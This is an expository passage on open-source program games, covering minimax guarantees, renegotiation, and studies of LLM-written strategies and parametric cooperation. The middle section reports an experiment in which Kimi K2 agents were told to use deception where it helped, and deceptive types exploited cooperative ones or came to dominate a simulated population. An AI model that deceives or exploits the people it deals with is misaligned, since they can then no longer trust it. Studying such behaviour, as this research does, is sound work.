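| Game | Minimax payoff | Lowest payoff in any efficient outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting game | 3/7 | 1 |
| Thermostats | −99.3 | −30 |
| Running Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 0 |
| Desert game | 0 | −5 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the outcome in which one player cooperates alone is efficient, because any outcome better for the cooperator gives the defector less than 5. The theorem therefore guarantees a player only 0, which is less than the 1 a player can secure by always defecting. The theorem is useful mainly in bargaining problems like the meeting game, where even the worst efficient outcome is better than a breakdown.

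If the theorem applied to the thermostats, it would guarantee 30 degrees, the only efficient outcome. But its assumptions fail in the 99-degree equilibrium. The programs in that equilibrium punish any change to the program text, including an added renegotiation clause. Renegotiation can prevent a bad outcome only if the other programs don't punish it.

The guarantee can't be much stronger under these assumptions. In the meeting game, a coin toss between slots 1 and 2 would give each player 2 on average. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players may end up with barely more than 1 each, even if their programs renegotiate for many rounds and improve the outcome in every round. This happens if each player expects the other to concede almost everything in the last round, and so offers very little before then.

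### Programs written by language models

Experiments give some indication of which outcomes players reach in practice. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* began by testing whether language models can understand the programs they would face. Twelve models current in 2025 read 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time, and 84.2% of the time after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings.

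The researchers then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. In each of ten runs, two agents played ten matches, and before each new match, each agent saw the program its opponent had used in the previous one. A match was either ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs of the running example, or a game of collecting coins on a grid. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

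All three types generally did best against the cooperative agents, though the others exploited them only moderately. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over successive matches and came to resemble tit for tat. They inspected the opponent's code most in the first match, then relied more on what the opponent had done.

The researchers used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which the more successful types spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could end up all cooperative or all deceptive, depending on the initial mix. In the coin game, the agents told simply to maximise their payoff always took over.

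These results provide little evidence about the threat of minimax punishment. Each match lasted several rounds, so programs could sustain cooperation by reacting to earlier moves without reading any code. The population model also included only three types of agent, and didn't test whether another program could have exploited the surviving type.

### Learning to cooperate by small steps

Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, replace programs with adjustable numbers. In their simplest model, each player i chooses a number θᵢ between −5 and 5, and cooperates with probability

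σ(θᵢ + γθⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The constant γ measures how strongly each player's behaviour responds to the other's number. Each player repeatedly adjusts their own number in whichever direction raises their payoff.

Suppose both players in the running Prisoner's Dilemma start at 0, so each cooperates half the time. Raising one's own probability of cooperating costs 1.5 points per unit, and raising the opponent's is worth 3.5. A small increase in a player's number raises the opponent's probability γ times as much as the player's own. The player therefore gains if 3.5γ is more than 1.5, or γ > 3/7. With R for the reward, S for the sucker's payoff, T for the temptation and P for the punishment, the general threshold is

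γ* = (T + P − R − S)/(R + T − P − S).

Todorov and colleagues tested 100 values of γ in each of four games, with 20 random starting points for each value. The players switched to cooperation near the predicted thresholds, which were 3/7 for this Prisoner's Dilemma, 5/7 for a harsher one and 1/7 for a version of Chicken.

Players can learn to cooperate even when mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium. With γ = 0.7, which is above the threshold, both players can end up at 5 and cooperate almost always. But one of them could then gain about 1 point by switching to a much lower number, such as −5, where that player would cooperate 18% of the time and the opponent would still cooperate 82% of the time. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points more than the minimax payoff, so a harsher punishment could deter this switch, but the one the formula produces is too mild. With γ = 1.5, the punishment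 is strong enough and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

Mutual defection, by contrast, is not an equilibrium at γ = 1.5, although it always is in an ordinary program game. If both players are at −5, one can move to 5, which makes the opponent cooperate 92% of the time while the player who moved still defects 92% of the time. The opponent's average payoff falls to about 0.3, below the minimax payoff of 1. A player in this model can't guarantee the minimax payoff because it can't choose to defect unconditionally.

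In another experiment, the players also used a small neural network to learn how strongly to respond to each other. They reached high payoffs when their initial response to each other was 1.5 times their response to their own number. When both responses started at zero, the players did not reliably learn to cooperate, even though the network could represent the cooperative solution.
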